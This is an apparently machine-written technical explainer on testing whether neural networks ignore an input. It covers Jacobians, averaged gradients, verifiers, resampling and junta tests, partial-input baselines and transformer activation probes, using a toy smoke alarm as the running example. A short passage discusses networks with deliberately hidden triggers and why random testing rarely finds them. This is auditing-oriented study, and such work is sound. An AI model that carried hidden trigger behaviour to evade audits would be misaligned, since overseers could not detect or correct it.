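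A ReLU network needs one more step. Each unit is either active, passing its sum on unchanged, or inactive, passing on zero. As long as none of the units switches, the network is linear. Its *Jacobian*, the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, is then

J = W(2) · D · W(1)

for one hidden layer, where D keeps the active units and removes the others. Deeper networks have one such D for each hidden layer. The alarm has two regions to consider when the temperature is above zero:

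| Smoke level | Active units | J (smoke, temperature, hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | h2, h3 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Above 0.5 | h1, h2, h3 | (8, 0, 0) |

Temperature's entry is zero in both rows. When an input's entry is zero in every region within the stated range, the output never changes with that input, so the network ignores it with δ = 0. The check has to cover every region, because the first row alone would suggest that the alarm ignores smoke as well.

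The work grows with the number of regions to check. A layer of 32 units can divide a space of three inputs into at most 5,489 regions, which a computer can check quickly. With 32 or more inputs, the limit is 2³², or about 4.3 billion, and additional layers multiply it. For larger networks, people therefore compute J only at points from a data set and average the results.

### Averaging over data

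The usual average is of JᵀJ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged:

M = average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the data

For a network with one output, the i-th diagonal entry of M is the average squared slope of the output with respect to input i. If the alarm's inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, half the readings have a smoke slope of 0 and half have a slope of 8, so the entry for smoke is (0 + 64)/2 = 32. The entries for temperature and hour are 0. Cancellation and rescaling cannot distort M, because it depends only on the data and the function the network computes.

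The averages do have weaknesses of their own. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, give a family of functions that includes

f = 0.1 · cos(100x1) + x2.

Changing x1 moves this output by at most 0.2, but the output oscillates so quickly with x1 that the average squared slope is 50 for x1 and only 1 for x2. Measured by this average, x1 looks fifty times more important than x2, even though it is nearly irrelevant.

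The opposite error comes from sampling too few points. Suppose an input switches the output from 0 to 1 over an interval covering 0.1% of the input's range, and the output is flat on both sides. A sample of 100 values drawn uniformly at random has a 90% chance of missing the interval, and if it does, every measured slope is zero.

A small average slope is much better evidence if the average covers the whole input range. For inputs that vary independently and evenly from 0 to 1, the numerator of an input's total influence is at most its average squared slope divided by π², so a small enough average squared slope guarantees a small influence. But an input with a small influence can still have a large average squared slope, as the cosine example shows.

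### When the first layer gives the same answer

Computing M takes both data and a working copy of the network, but the first-layer weights alone may often hold much the same information. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues proposed this in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022; later version in *Science*, 2024). They claim that after training, the matrix WᵀW, where W is the table of first-layer weights, is approximately proportional to M. The diagonal entries of WᵀW are the squared column norms of W, so if they are right, column norms are a reasonable guide to which inputs the network uses.

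Researchers found correlations between 0.970 and 0.998 for four networks that classify photographs of faces by features such as smiling or wearing a necktie. Across 121 tasks with tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85. For those tasks, they started the first layer near zero and subtracted the starting weights before comparing. The correlation may be lower for an ordinary network whose starting weights are lost.

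In one of their examples, a network trained to detect lipstick correctly classified 90.79% of test photographs, but both WᵀW and M highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%.

For linear networks there is a proof. Call two layers balanced if W(1)W(1)ᵀ = W(2)ᵀW(2), which roughly means that neither layer has taken on more of the scale than the other. Then

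JᵀJ = W(1)ᵀ W(2)ᵀ W(2) W(1) = W(1)ᵀ W(1) W(1)ᵀ W(1) = (W(1)ᵀW(1))².

So the first-layer matrix is the square root of JᵀJ. Tansley and colleagues extend this to L layers, where the matrix is the L-th root of JᵀJ. They also prove that, with weight decay, the relation comes to hold even if the layers start unbalanced. Their proof uses a result by Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) that weight decay removes the imbalance exponentially fast. Rescaling h1 by 0.01, by contrast, makes the layers badly unbalanced.

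The root matters when a network has several outputs. Suppose a balanced five-layer linear network has two outputs, each depending on a different input, with slopes of 1 and 1/32. The column norms are 1 and 1/2, because the fifth root of 1/32 is 1/2. Someone comparing the norms would think the slopes differ by a factor of 2, when they differ by a factor of 32. With a single output, the column norms are proportional to the slopes.

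No such proof exists for ReLU networks in general, and Tansley and colleagues give a counterexample. A network with two units can compute ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), and its WᵀW has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But when positive and negative inputs are equally common, M has off-diagonal entries half the size of its diagonal ones, and no power of M is proportional to WᵀW. Adding a third unit with incoming weights of 1 and 1 and an outgoing weight of 0 produces a perfect match. The new unit has no effect on the output, so even a perfect match is no evidence that every weight matters.

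A larger failure comes from Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*. They trained a network with squared activations to compute

y = 0.02 · x1x2 + x3x4

on data in which almost every example was (1, 1, 0, 0). Only one in 100,000 came from a wider grid of values. At the common point, changing x3 alone has no effect because x4 is zero, so M is concentrated on x1 and x2. The weights are concentrated on x3 and x4, because their product has the much larger coefficient. The similarity between the two matrices was below 0.068, where 1 would be a perfect match.

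In this example, M describes what matters on typical data, where x3 and x4 rarely affect the output. But x3 and x4 can change the output far more than x1 and x2 can, and the weights reflect this. An auditor worried about rare inputs would therefore learn more from the weights than from M.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also explain where the weights come from. When training with weight decay has settled, the pull of the decay on each weight exactly offsets the pull of the errors. With λ for the strength of the decay, this gives

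WᵀW = −(1/λ) · average of (gradient of the error with respect to the input) · (input)ᵀ.

This formula reached a similarity of 0.994 on the same problem. It was also generally closer than M on networks trained to classify handwritten digits and small photographs. However, using it requires the training data and the correct answers as well as the network.

Other experiments suggest that the match depends on training. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports that the similarity is typically high but below 1, and varies with the starting weights, architecture, data and training procedure. In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, Kumar (2026) used a version of Muon, a training method whose steps stay the same length even when the gradient becomes small. The leading directions of M lined up with the task-relevant directions, but the squared weights did not always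 concentrate there. Kumar cautions that this does not by itself contradict a link between a network's weights and its own M.

Column norms are therefore most reliable when a network started from small weights and was trained with ordinary gradient descent and weight decay. If it is unknown how the network was trained, evaluating the Jacobian at a few thousand points takes little compute and requires none of these assumptions.

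### Ignored directions

The off-diagonal entries of M contain information about combinations of inputs. For any direction z in the input space, zᵀMz is the average squared slope of the output along that direction. A network can respond to each of several inputs and still not respond to some combination of changes in them.

A unit that computes ReLU(x1 + x2) is the simplest example. Raising x1 and lowering x2 by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged, so moving in the direction (1, −1) has no effect on the output. The unit still uses both inputs, since changing either one alone can change the output.

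Any network with fewer first-layer units than inputs has directions like this. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs. If they feed 32 units, a change to the image has no effect when it leaves all 32 weighted sums unchanged. This imposes 32 linear conditions on 784 numbers, so at least 784 − 32 = 752 independent directions satisfy them. The network ignores about 96% of the dimensions of its input space, though every pixel may still affect its output.

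A network with random weights gives the same count, because the count comes from the layer sizes, so it can't be used to infer what training selected. Following an ignored direction may also require values outside the stated range. Pixels must stay between black and white, and in the game networks from the previous section each input only marks whether an object is in a square, so most of their ignored directions do not correspond to any possible board.

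The directions that affect the output show what training selected. Tansley and colleagues trained ReLU networks on functions of 20 inputs that vary along only five directions, then examined the singular values of the first-layer weights, which measure how strongly the layer responds along a set of perpendicular directions. Five singular values were large and the rest much smaller at every depth from two to five layers, and the separation became clearer with more training data.

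A count like this can reveal a narrow detector that the column norms would miss. For example, a network might respond only to a weighted sum of all 784 pixels, such as their average brightness. No column would be weak, but the network's behaviour would still follow a short rule about one number.

### Proving that an input is ignored

To establish that an input never matters, which averages over data cannot do, researchers can use a verifier. This program searches for inputs that violate a stated property and returns either an example or a proof that none exists.

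Testing this property means comparing two runs of the network, so the usual approach is to build a larger network containing two copies of the original with the same weights. The copies share every input except input i, which can differ between them. A final unit subtracts one output from the other. The verifier then searches for input values in the range R that make the difference larger than δ. If it finds any, they show that changing input i alone can change the output by more than δ. If it proves that none exist, input i meets the definition of ignored.

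In the alarm, the two copies share the smoke level and the hour but have separate temperatures. Unit h1 receives the same smoke level in both copies, so its contributions cancel. The sums inside h2 and h3 are never negative, so both units can be treated as linear, and their contributions sum to 3x2 − 3x2 = 0 in each copy. The difference between the outputs is therefore zero, which completes the proof.

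The method can also test whether a group of inputs matters jointly, including through small effects that add up. Each copy then gets its own value for every input in the group.

#### Why the cost grows

A verifier has to allow for each ReLU being active or inactive. Fixing every unit's state leaves a set of linear equations and inequalities that standard methods solve quickly. But 32 units have up to 2³² combinations of states, and two copies of them have up to 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. Verifiers avoid checking most of these by using bounds like the one for inactive units, which settle many states in advance. This works well when the range is small, but over a wide range more units can switch, leaving more cases to check.

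Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) show in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that deciding whether a ReLU network ignores a given input is coNP-complete, so the difficulty is not just a weakness of current verifiers. They consider classifiers whose inputs are all 0 or 1, and note that many of their results carry over to real numbers. A pair of inputs can quickly disprove the claim that the network ignores a given input, but every known method for confirming it takes exponentially long in the worst case.

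Surprisingly, the problem is just as hard, by this measure, for a single threshold on a weighted sum. Suppose that a, b, c and d are each 0 or 1, and the classifier says yes when

6a + 10b + 15c + d ≥ T.

Input d changes the decision only if the other three terms add up to exactly T − 1. This can happen when T = 22, since 6 + 15 = 21, but not when T = 24, because no combination of 6, 10 and 15 makes 23. So when T = 24 the classifier ignores d, even though d has a non-zero weight in the sum. Three terms have only eight combinations to check, but a hundred terms have 2¹⁰⁰. Checking whether any combination adds up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which Bassan and colleagues use in their proof.

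To find all the ignored inputs, one can start with the full set and try removing inputs one at a time, keeping a removal if the remaining inputs still determine the decision. The inputs that remain at the end always form the same smallest set, whatever order one tries them in. A network with 500 inputs therefore needs 500 calls to a verifier, rather than one for every possible subset. Explaining a single decision is harder in this respect, because exponentially many minimal sets of inputs can each guarantee it.

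The uniqueness depends on every combination of input values being possible. If two inputs are always equal, either one can replace the other, and which one remains depends on the order of removal. The uniqueness also depends on the claim being exact. If some error is allowed, it may be possible to remove either of two inputs but not both.

Trained networks rarely ignore an input exactly, so a verifier set to δ = 0 will usually find a tiny difference and reject the claim. To be useful, the tolerance must be large enough to permit such differences but small enough to exclude any that matter. A check could also allow rare exceptions, but doing this exactly means counting how many combinations of inputs leave the decision unchanged. That problem belongs to a class called #P, which computer scientists believe to be even harder, so in practice people estimate the proportion by sampling.

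## Changing the inputs and watching the output

Sampling needs only a working copy of the network. Rescaled units and cancelling weights cannot mislead it, because it never looks at the weights. The basic procedure is the *resampling test*:

1. Take a reading from the data, run the network on it and record the output.
2. Replace one input's value with a value from elsewhere, leaving the other inputs alone.
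3. Run the network again and check whether the decision flipped, or how far the output moved.
4. Repeat many times and report the share of trials with a flip.

Suppose the toy alarm receives a smoke level of 0.7, a temperature of 0.3 and an hour of 0.5. Its output is 0.6, so the alarm sounds. Redrawing the temperature never flips the decision, because h2 and h3 cancel and the output stays at 0.6. Redrawing the smoke level flips it when the old and new values fall on opposite sides of 0.625, the level above which the alarm sounds. If smoke levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the probability of this is 2 × 0.625 × 0.375 ≈ 0.47.

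A popular variant, which Breiman introduced in 2001, shuffles one input's values among the cases and measures how much the network's error rises. This measure can miss an input that affects the output. For example, if a yes/no network is right only half the time, shuffling an input may correct as many answers as it spoils, leaving the error unchanged. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that the rise in squared error equals the average squared change in output if the network predicts perfectly. For other networks, it is safer to compare the outputs before and after shuffling.

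### What to put in the input's place

The result can depend heavily on the replacement value. Suppose a room has two thermometers with readings x1 and x2, and a small network computes x1 − x2 and signals a fault when the readings differ by more than 1 degree. The room's temperature averages 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 5, and each thermometer adds its own error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the temperature and both errors are normally distributed, the readings typically differ by about 0.14 degrees, and the network almost never signals a fault.

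Here is what happens when a tester replaces the first thermometer's reading:

| Replacement for x1 | Share of trials with a fault signal | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | nearly 100% | What if the thermometer went dead and read 0? |
| The mean, 20 | 84% | What if it got stuck at its average reading? |
| A reading from another case | 89% | Does the network respond to x1 when x2 stays the same? |
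| A reading drawn given x2 | practically 0% | Do ordinary differences between the thermometers change the decision? |

Shuffling combines a warm reading with a cold one, so the network signals a fault in most trials. Drawing x1 given x2 produces another pair of nearly equal readings, and the network signals no fault. Shuffling typically changes x1 − x2 by about 7 degrees, while drawing x1 given x2 changes it by about 0.2 degrees.

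Both results are correct. The network's only task is to compare the two thermometers, so it does use the first one, but that thermometer's reading almost never changes the decision while both work. An engineer who ran only the conditional test might disconnect the first thermometer and disable the fault detector.

The conditional figure also depends on what the tester divides it by. The 0.2-degree change is small compared with the room's temperature but large compared with the network's usual output. Dividing by the output's variance, as the total influence does, gives x1 a score of almost 1. The sum x1 + x2, as shown earlier, gets a score near 0. Testers should therefore report the absolute change as well as the ratio.

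Zero and the mean are convenient because they need no data beyond the case at hand. However, each tests the network against only one other value. In the quiet building, where smoke passes the threshold once in a thousand readings, setting smoke to 0 flips 0.1% of decisions and setting it to 1 flips 99.9%. In a photograph, zero usually means black, and a black patch may itself be a cue. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list blurred images and paraphrased sentences among the alternatives, and argue that no choice is free of assumptions.

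For the claim that a network ignores an input, shuffling fits the definition best, because it moves the input while the others stay fixed. The average squared change it causes, halved, is

τ′ = ½ · average of (f(x with input i redrawn independently) − f(x))².

Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that τ′ is zero only when the function does not depend on the input. The proof applies to the exact average, which a finite sample only estimates. If the new value is drawn from the distribution of input i given the others, the same formula gives the numerator of the total Sobol' index.

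#### Credit for an input that the model never receives

Conditional replacement causes a different problem in methods that hide several inputs at once, such as the Shapley value. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the model's expected output when that input is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict whether a person would die within five years. Its inputs were age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but they also computed a Shapley value for body mass index, which the model didn't use. Body mass index scored zero when they filled in the hidden inputs independently of the revealed ones, but received credit when they filled them in conditional on the revealed ones, because it is correlated with inputs the model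 uses.

The resampling test avoids this error even with conditional draws. It changes only one input and leaves the others as they are, so an ignored input always scores zero.

Chen and colleagues describe independent replacement as "true to the model" and conditional replacement as "true to the data", and they prefer the conditional version for some scientific work. In one experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to pick only a few inputs from each correlated group. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had not picked. But recovering the genes that affect the drug response doesn't show which genes the model uses.

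### Combinations that never occur

The main objection to shuffling is that it produces impossible cases. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men, who never appear in its training data.

To measure the effect, they simulated data from a weighted sum of ten inputs, so they knew how much each one mattered. The first five had equal weights. When all ten were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly for linear models, random forests and neural networks with 20 hidden units. They then gave the first two a correlation of 0.9. The ranking stayed correct for the linear models, but for the forests and neural networks, shuffling now ranked these two above the other three inputs of equal weight, and often above an input with a larger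 weight.

Hooker and Mentch conclude that shuffling is misleading when inputs are correlated. That is true if the aim is to learn which inputs matter in the data, but shuffling may still have been right about the networks. They may have responded more strongly to the first two inputs where there were no training examples, and shuffling would have measured that response correctly. Whether that response matters depends on which inputs the claim covers. For example, a claim about every combination of values includes pregnant men, whom a claim about hospital patients would leave out.

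For claims about realistic cases, Borgonovo and colleagues offer a more careful way to redraw an input:

1. Convert every input to a normal distribution by rank, so that the lowest value becomes the lowest normal score, and so on.
2. Predict the chosen input's score from the other inputs' scores, and record the error for each case.
3. Shuffle these errors among the cases and add them back to the predictions.
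4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

In an example with two inputs whose correlation was 0.95, ordinary shuffling created points far from the data. Shuffling the errors without the rank conversion kept the new points closer to the data but still put some outside the possible range. Adding the conversion kept the new points among the original ones. The method exactly reproduces the data's distribution if the converted scores are jointly normal, which may not be true of real data.

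Redrawing an input conditional on the other inputs measures what it adds to them. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that this method estimates the same quantity as removing the input, refitting the model and recording the loss of accuracy. That loss is small when another input duplicates the one removed.

The effect of this choice varies between data sets. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compared the rankings from independent draws with those from draws from similar cases, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. τ was only 0.47 to 0.58 for California house prices, where latitude and longitude are strongly correlated, but 0.80 to 0.82 for insurance data. The paper recommends reporting both kinds of result when inputs are strongly correlated, which seems sensible because a large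 gap between them is informative.

### How many trials are enough?

A resampling test can only find effects that show up in its sample. If redrawing an input flips the decision with probability p, then n independent trials all miss the effect with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an effect appears in a fraction p of trials, seeing it at least once with 95% confidence takes about 3/p independent trials. That is about 300 trials for an effect that appears in one trial in a hundred, and about 3,000 for one that appears in one in a thousand. For 99% confidence, the number is about 4.6/p. If the output never flips in 3,000 trials, this supports the claim that the flip rate is below 0.1%, but not that it is zero.

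The trials also have to be independent. If three thousand trials reuse the same hundred records, they may all miss a case that those records don't contain.

A test can easily miss a rare effect. The unit ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1.98) from the previous section is active on only 0.0002 of readings. Suppose someone adds it to the toy alarm with an outgoing weight so large that the alarm sounds almost every time the unit is active. Resampling the temperature then flips the alarm in about 2 × 0.0002 × 0.625 = 0.00025 of trials. The 2 is there because each trial tries two temperatures, and the 0.625 because smoke must not already be sounding the alarm. A thousand trials still miss the effect 78% of the time, compared with 82% for a thousand random readings. Detecting it with 95% confidence takes about 12,000 trials.

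One well-chosen trial would be enough. With no smoke and the hour at 1, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 sets off the alarm. Anyone who has read the weights would know to try this. Even without them, testing every combination of lowest and highest values takes only eight runs for three inputs. But the number of combinations doubles with each further input, and extremes can miss an effect in the middle. For example,

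ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.6)

is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, and 0.1 at x = 0.5.

Deliberately hidden behaviour is much harder to find this way. If a network misbehaves only when 20 yes/no inputs have particular values, setting the inputs at random triggers the misbehaviour about once in a million tries, so a 95% chance of finding it requires about 3 million tries. With 40 such inputs, it requires more than 3 trillion. Using a language model to choose the test inputs doesn't improve these odds unless it has some information about the trigger.

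Summary statistics can also hide a rare effect that appears in the sample. *AICO* (2025), a significance test for inputs, measures an input's importance by its median effect across cases. If an input changes the result in 1% of cases and has no effect in the rest, its median effect is zero. The largest change and the share of cases where the change exceeds δ are better measures for checking whether a network ignores an input.

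### Finding a few inputs among a thousand

Redrawing all the supposedly ignored inputs together is usually better than testing them one at a time, which is slow when there are many inputs and can miss small effects that add up. *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally* (Blais, 2009) proves that when inputs are independent, a group's flip rate is at least as high as that of any member and no higher than the sum of the members' rates. A low rate for the group is therefore evidence that every input in it has a low rate.

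When the group does cause flips, the next step is to find which input is responsible. Suppose a network has 1,024 inputs and makes different decisions on two readings, x and y. A third reading copies x but takes the values of half its inputs from y. The network's decision on this reading must differ from its decision on x or on y. If it differs from the decision on x, some input in the replaced half matters, and if it differs from the decision on y, some input in the other half matters.

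Either way, the first run narrows the search from 1,024 inputs to 512 and leaves a pair of readings that differ only in those inputs. Each further run halves the number again, so one input is left after ten runs. The final two readings differ only in that input but get different decisions, which proves that the network uses it.

Blais, who credits the idea to Blum, Hellerstein and Littlestone, builds a complete test around this search. A function is a k-junta if it depends on at most k of its input variables, and is ε-far from being one if every k-junta disagrees with it on at least a fraction ε of possible inputs. *Junta testing* means telling these two cases apart. The test must answer correctly with probability at least 2/3 in each case, and may give either answer for functions in between.

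The procedure starts with every input under suspicion:

1. Draw a random reading and redraw all the inputs still under suspicion.
2. If the decision flips, use the binary search to find an input that matters, and remove it from the suspects.
3. If this finds more than k inputs, reject the claim that the function is a k-junta.
4. After 12(k + 1)/ε rounds without a rejection, accept the claim.

The procedure never rejects a true k-junta, because it counts an input only after changing that input has changed the output. With k = 3 and ε = 0.01, it takes at most 9,640 runs, made up of 4,800 rounds of two runs each and four searches of ten runs each. Testing 1,024 inputs separately for a flip rate of 1% would take about 614,000 runs and could still miss many small effects that add up.

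The search also works when the output is the parity of three inputs. Redrawing all the inputs flips the output half the time, and the search then finds the three inputs one by one.

The binary search takes one more run each time the number of inputs doubles. Blais avoids this increase by randomly dividing the inputs into blocks and searching for a block instead of a single input. The number of runs is then at most proportional to k/ε + k log k, however many inputs there are. This matters more in theory than in practice, because for k = 3 and ε = 0.01 his proof uses far more than 1,024 blocks.

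#### Later bounds

For a fixed ε, no method can improve on Blais's bound by more than a constant factor, because Sağlam later proved that some functions require a number of runs proportional to k log k. The bound also relies on the test choosing each run based on earlier results. Chen, Servedio and colleagues (2017), in *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing*, prove that a test that fixes all its runs in advance needs roughly k^(3/2)/ε runs over a wide range of settings.

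*Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2026) describes a test that can need fewer runs when ε is very small. The number of runs is proportional to k·2ᵏ + 1/ε, rather than k/ε. For k = 3 and ε of one in a million, this is about 1 million runs instead of 3 million, ignoring constant factors. At k = 20 and the same ε, the advantage is gone, because k·2ᵏ alone is about 21 million, while k/ε is 20 million.

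Detectors that rarely fire pose a different problem. In the quiet building, a function that always outputs "no alarm" agrees with the real alarm on 99.9% of readings, so at ε = 0.01 a junta test could accept the claim that the alarm depends on no inputs. *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2025) solves this by dividing the number of disagreements by the number of inputs on which the tested function outputs yes. The test also receives random examples of those inputs, and needs about (k/ε) log(k/ε) runs and examples.

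A tester can apply the same idea to ordinary resampling by starting from recorded alarms. Redrawing the smoke level then flips the decision 99.9% of the time, compared with 0.2% when starting from random readings.

The right k is often unknown. In *Testing Juntas*, Blais suggests trying k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until the test accepts. With high probability, k inputs are then enough to approximate the function within ε, and the function depends on at least k/2 inputs.

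Most of these guarantees assume that the inputs vary independently, so they share the weakness of shuffling. *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2019) gives a test that works for any distribution, even an unknown one, and runs the function a number of times proportional to (k/ε) log(k/ε). The test measures disagreement on the data's distribution, but it can run the function on any input, including combinations that never occur in the data.

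### Training a new model on part of the input

All the tests so far examine an existing network. Researchers often run a similar-sounding experiment in which they remove part of the input and train a new model on the rest. If the new model does well, the remaining input contains enough information for the task, but this doesn't show that the original network relied on it.

Suppose smoke and temperature always rose together in the alarm's training data. A new network trained on temperature alone would get every training example right. But the original alarm ignores temperature, so it would stay silent in a hot room without smoke, while the new one would sound.

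The best-known experiments of this kind come from natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model on the hypotheses alone. Nobody should be able to tell whether a sentence follows from another without seeing the other, yet the model beat the strategy of always giving the most common label on six of ten data sets. These are four of its test scores:

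| Data set | How the hypotheses were made | Hypothesis only | Most common label | Best reported system in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 69.0% | 34.3% | 89.3% |
| SPR | Templates | 86.6% | 65.4% | 80.6% |
| SciTail | From science questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% | 77.3% |
| SICK | Rules for altering sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |

Poliak and colleagues counted how often each word in SNLI's hypotheses appeared with each label, and found that many hypotheses contained at least one word strongly associated with a single label. If nearly every hypothesis containing "sleeping" were a contradiction, for example, a model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the word appeared.

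This proves that the data permit a shortcut, but not that a model trained on both sentences uses it. The best system's 20-point lead on SNLI suggests that it was using some information from the premise. To test such a model, one could give each hypothesis a premise from another pair and count how often the answer changes. Many answers should change if the model uses both sentences, and few if it has learned only the give-away words.

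A poor score on partial input doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the shortcut may depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. For example, a model might answer "implies" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. A model trained on hypotheses alone could never learn this rule.

Researchers still use the method. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains a hypothesis-only model on top of ELECTRA, an existing language model, as part of an effort to make inference models rely less on such cues.

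#### Skin cancer without the lesion

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, did the same with images. They trained networks to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, on one collection of 872 images and another of 2,594, and removed more of the lesion at each stage. First they blacked out the lesion but left its outline. Then they covered it with a black rectangle, which hid the outline too. Finally, they made every rectangle at least 250 × 250 pixels, about 70% of the 299 × 299 image. At each stage they altered the training and test images in the same way.

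The measure of performance was the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion, with 50% being chance. The benchmark was a group of 157 German dermatologists, who had achieved 67% on 100 complete images. Networks trained on images with no visible lesion scored higher.

The comparison with dermatologists is rough because the dermatologists judged different images. The final stage also didn't hide lesion size completely, since the largest lesions had larger rectangles. Still, something outside the lesion must have helped the network. Likely candidates include rulers, ink marks, gel bubbles and dark corners, which can differ between clinics and cameras.

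These networks were never given a whole lesion, so their success doesn't show that an ordinary classifier ignores lesions. To test that, researchers would need to take a classifier trained on complete images and replace the lesion in each test image with one from another patient.

### Deleting most of the input from a trained model

Other experiments do remove parts of the input to the trained model. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) introduced *input reduction*, which uses gradients to estimate which word in a text matters least to the model's prediction, deletes that word, and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. The paper applied it to models that judge film reviews, answer quiz questions and compare pairs of texts. People were less accurate on the shortened texts, but the models kept their original predictions.

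*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports a similar result for photographs. It searches for a small set of pixels that is enough on its own for a confident prediction. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, models trained on whole images stayed confident with 95% of the image masked. That left about 51 of 1,024 pixels, in which people could not recognise anything. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, pixels along the border were sufficient for both training and testing. Because the ImageNet result also involves training on the borders themselves, it is partly a finding about the data.

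The CIFAR-10 results do not show that the models ignore 95% of each image. Suppose a network outputs yes when at least one of two switches is on. If both are on, turning off the second leaves the output unchanged, so the first is sufficient. Turning off the first instead would show that the second is sufficient too. The network still uses both switches, because each one determines the output when the other is off.

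The masked pixels had also been replaced with something uninformative. A stricter test would keep the 51 pixels and fill the other 973 with parts of other photographs. If the prediction then followed the new content, the model was using the other 973 too, and the 51 had been enough only because nothing in the rest of the image contradicted them.

These experiments show that a classifier needs very little of its input to make a confident prediction. They can also suggest a short rule to test, because testers can see which words or pixels repeatedly remain after the deletions. The same method works on larger systems, where testers may remove an entire image or instruction.

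## Checking activations in large models

Removing an instruction from a large model's input shows whether the model's behaviour depends on the instruction, but not where inside the model the instruction's influence ends. In a small network, the first-layer weights are a place to start looking. They are much less informative in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, because none of them are specific to the instruction.

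A transformer receives text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token's list of numbers in an embedding table, and it uses the same table at every position. The word "left" therefore gets the same numbers in a question, an instruction or a quoted email. Measuring the size of these lists might identify words that did not appear in training, but it cannot determine whether the model uses its instructions. Images pose the same problem as in a convolutional network, because most models that accept them apply the same weights to every patch.

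What a position takes from the rest of the input depends on *attention*, which the model computes afresh for each input. The model compares a vector from the receiving position with a vector from every position available to it, and each comparison gives a score. It then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

attention weight on position j = exp(score_j) / Σ exp(score_k)

Suppose that, at the position that produces the answer, the attention scores are 4 for the instruction and 0 for the image. The attention weights are then 98% and 2%. A different question might reverse the scores, and therefore the attention weights, without changing any of the model's stored weights. Researchers have to run the model and follow the activations to find out what it uses.

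### Following a difference through the layers

Each position in a transformer has a vector of activations called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to that vector. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. To test whether a model uses an instruction, researchers can:

1. Run the model on two inputs that differ only in the instruction, preferably with the same number of tokens so that the positions line up.
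2. Record the residual stream at every layer, at the position that produces the answer.
3. Measure how far apart the two runs are at each layer, using the typical distance between unrelated inputs as a yardstick.
4. Copy activations from one run into the other and check whether the output follows.

The two runs' activations differ from the start at the instruction's positions, but they begin identical at the answer position because the token there is the same. They diverge there only when attention brings in information from the instruction. If they are still identical after the last layer, changing the instruction had no effect at that position. More often, a difference appears in the early or middle layers and then shrinks. The layer where it fades is a good place to look for where the instruction stops mattering.

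A small difference in activations can still have a large effect, though. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two robot policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Reversing a direction word, such as "left" to "right", barely changed the pattern of GR00T's activations, yet it had some of the largest effects on the predicted movement. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the activations for direction words lie close together, so a small change from one to another has a large effect. The toy alarm does something similar when smoke rises from 0.62 to 0.63. A fading difference is therefore a reason to try step 4, but can't replace it.

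### Present but not used

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. In the toy alarm, unit h2 equals three times the temperature, so a probe that divides h2 by 3 recovers the temperature exactly. The alarm's output still doesn't depend on temperature, because h3 cancels h2.

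In a transformer, a successful probe is even less surprising, since the instruction's words are in the input. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained probes on the late layers of five robot policies. In every policy, a probe identified the kind of prompt with over 99% accuracy. But the policies often did not act according to the prompt's meaning. π0.5 completed a task in 29 of 30 runs when told *not* to do it, compared with 26 of 30 when given the ordinary instruction.

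High attention on an input doesn't prove that the model uses it either. Each attention weight is multiplied by a content vector, which may be small. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 10 contributes 1. Because a position's attention weights must add up to 1, some can be high even when no other position has useful information. Earlier layers also mix information between positions, so in deeper layers the vector at an instruction's position may contain information from the image. Even when attention does transfer the instruction's content, a later layer can cancel it.

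### Copying activations between runs

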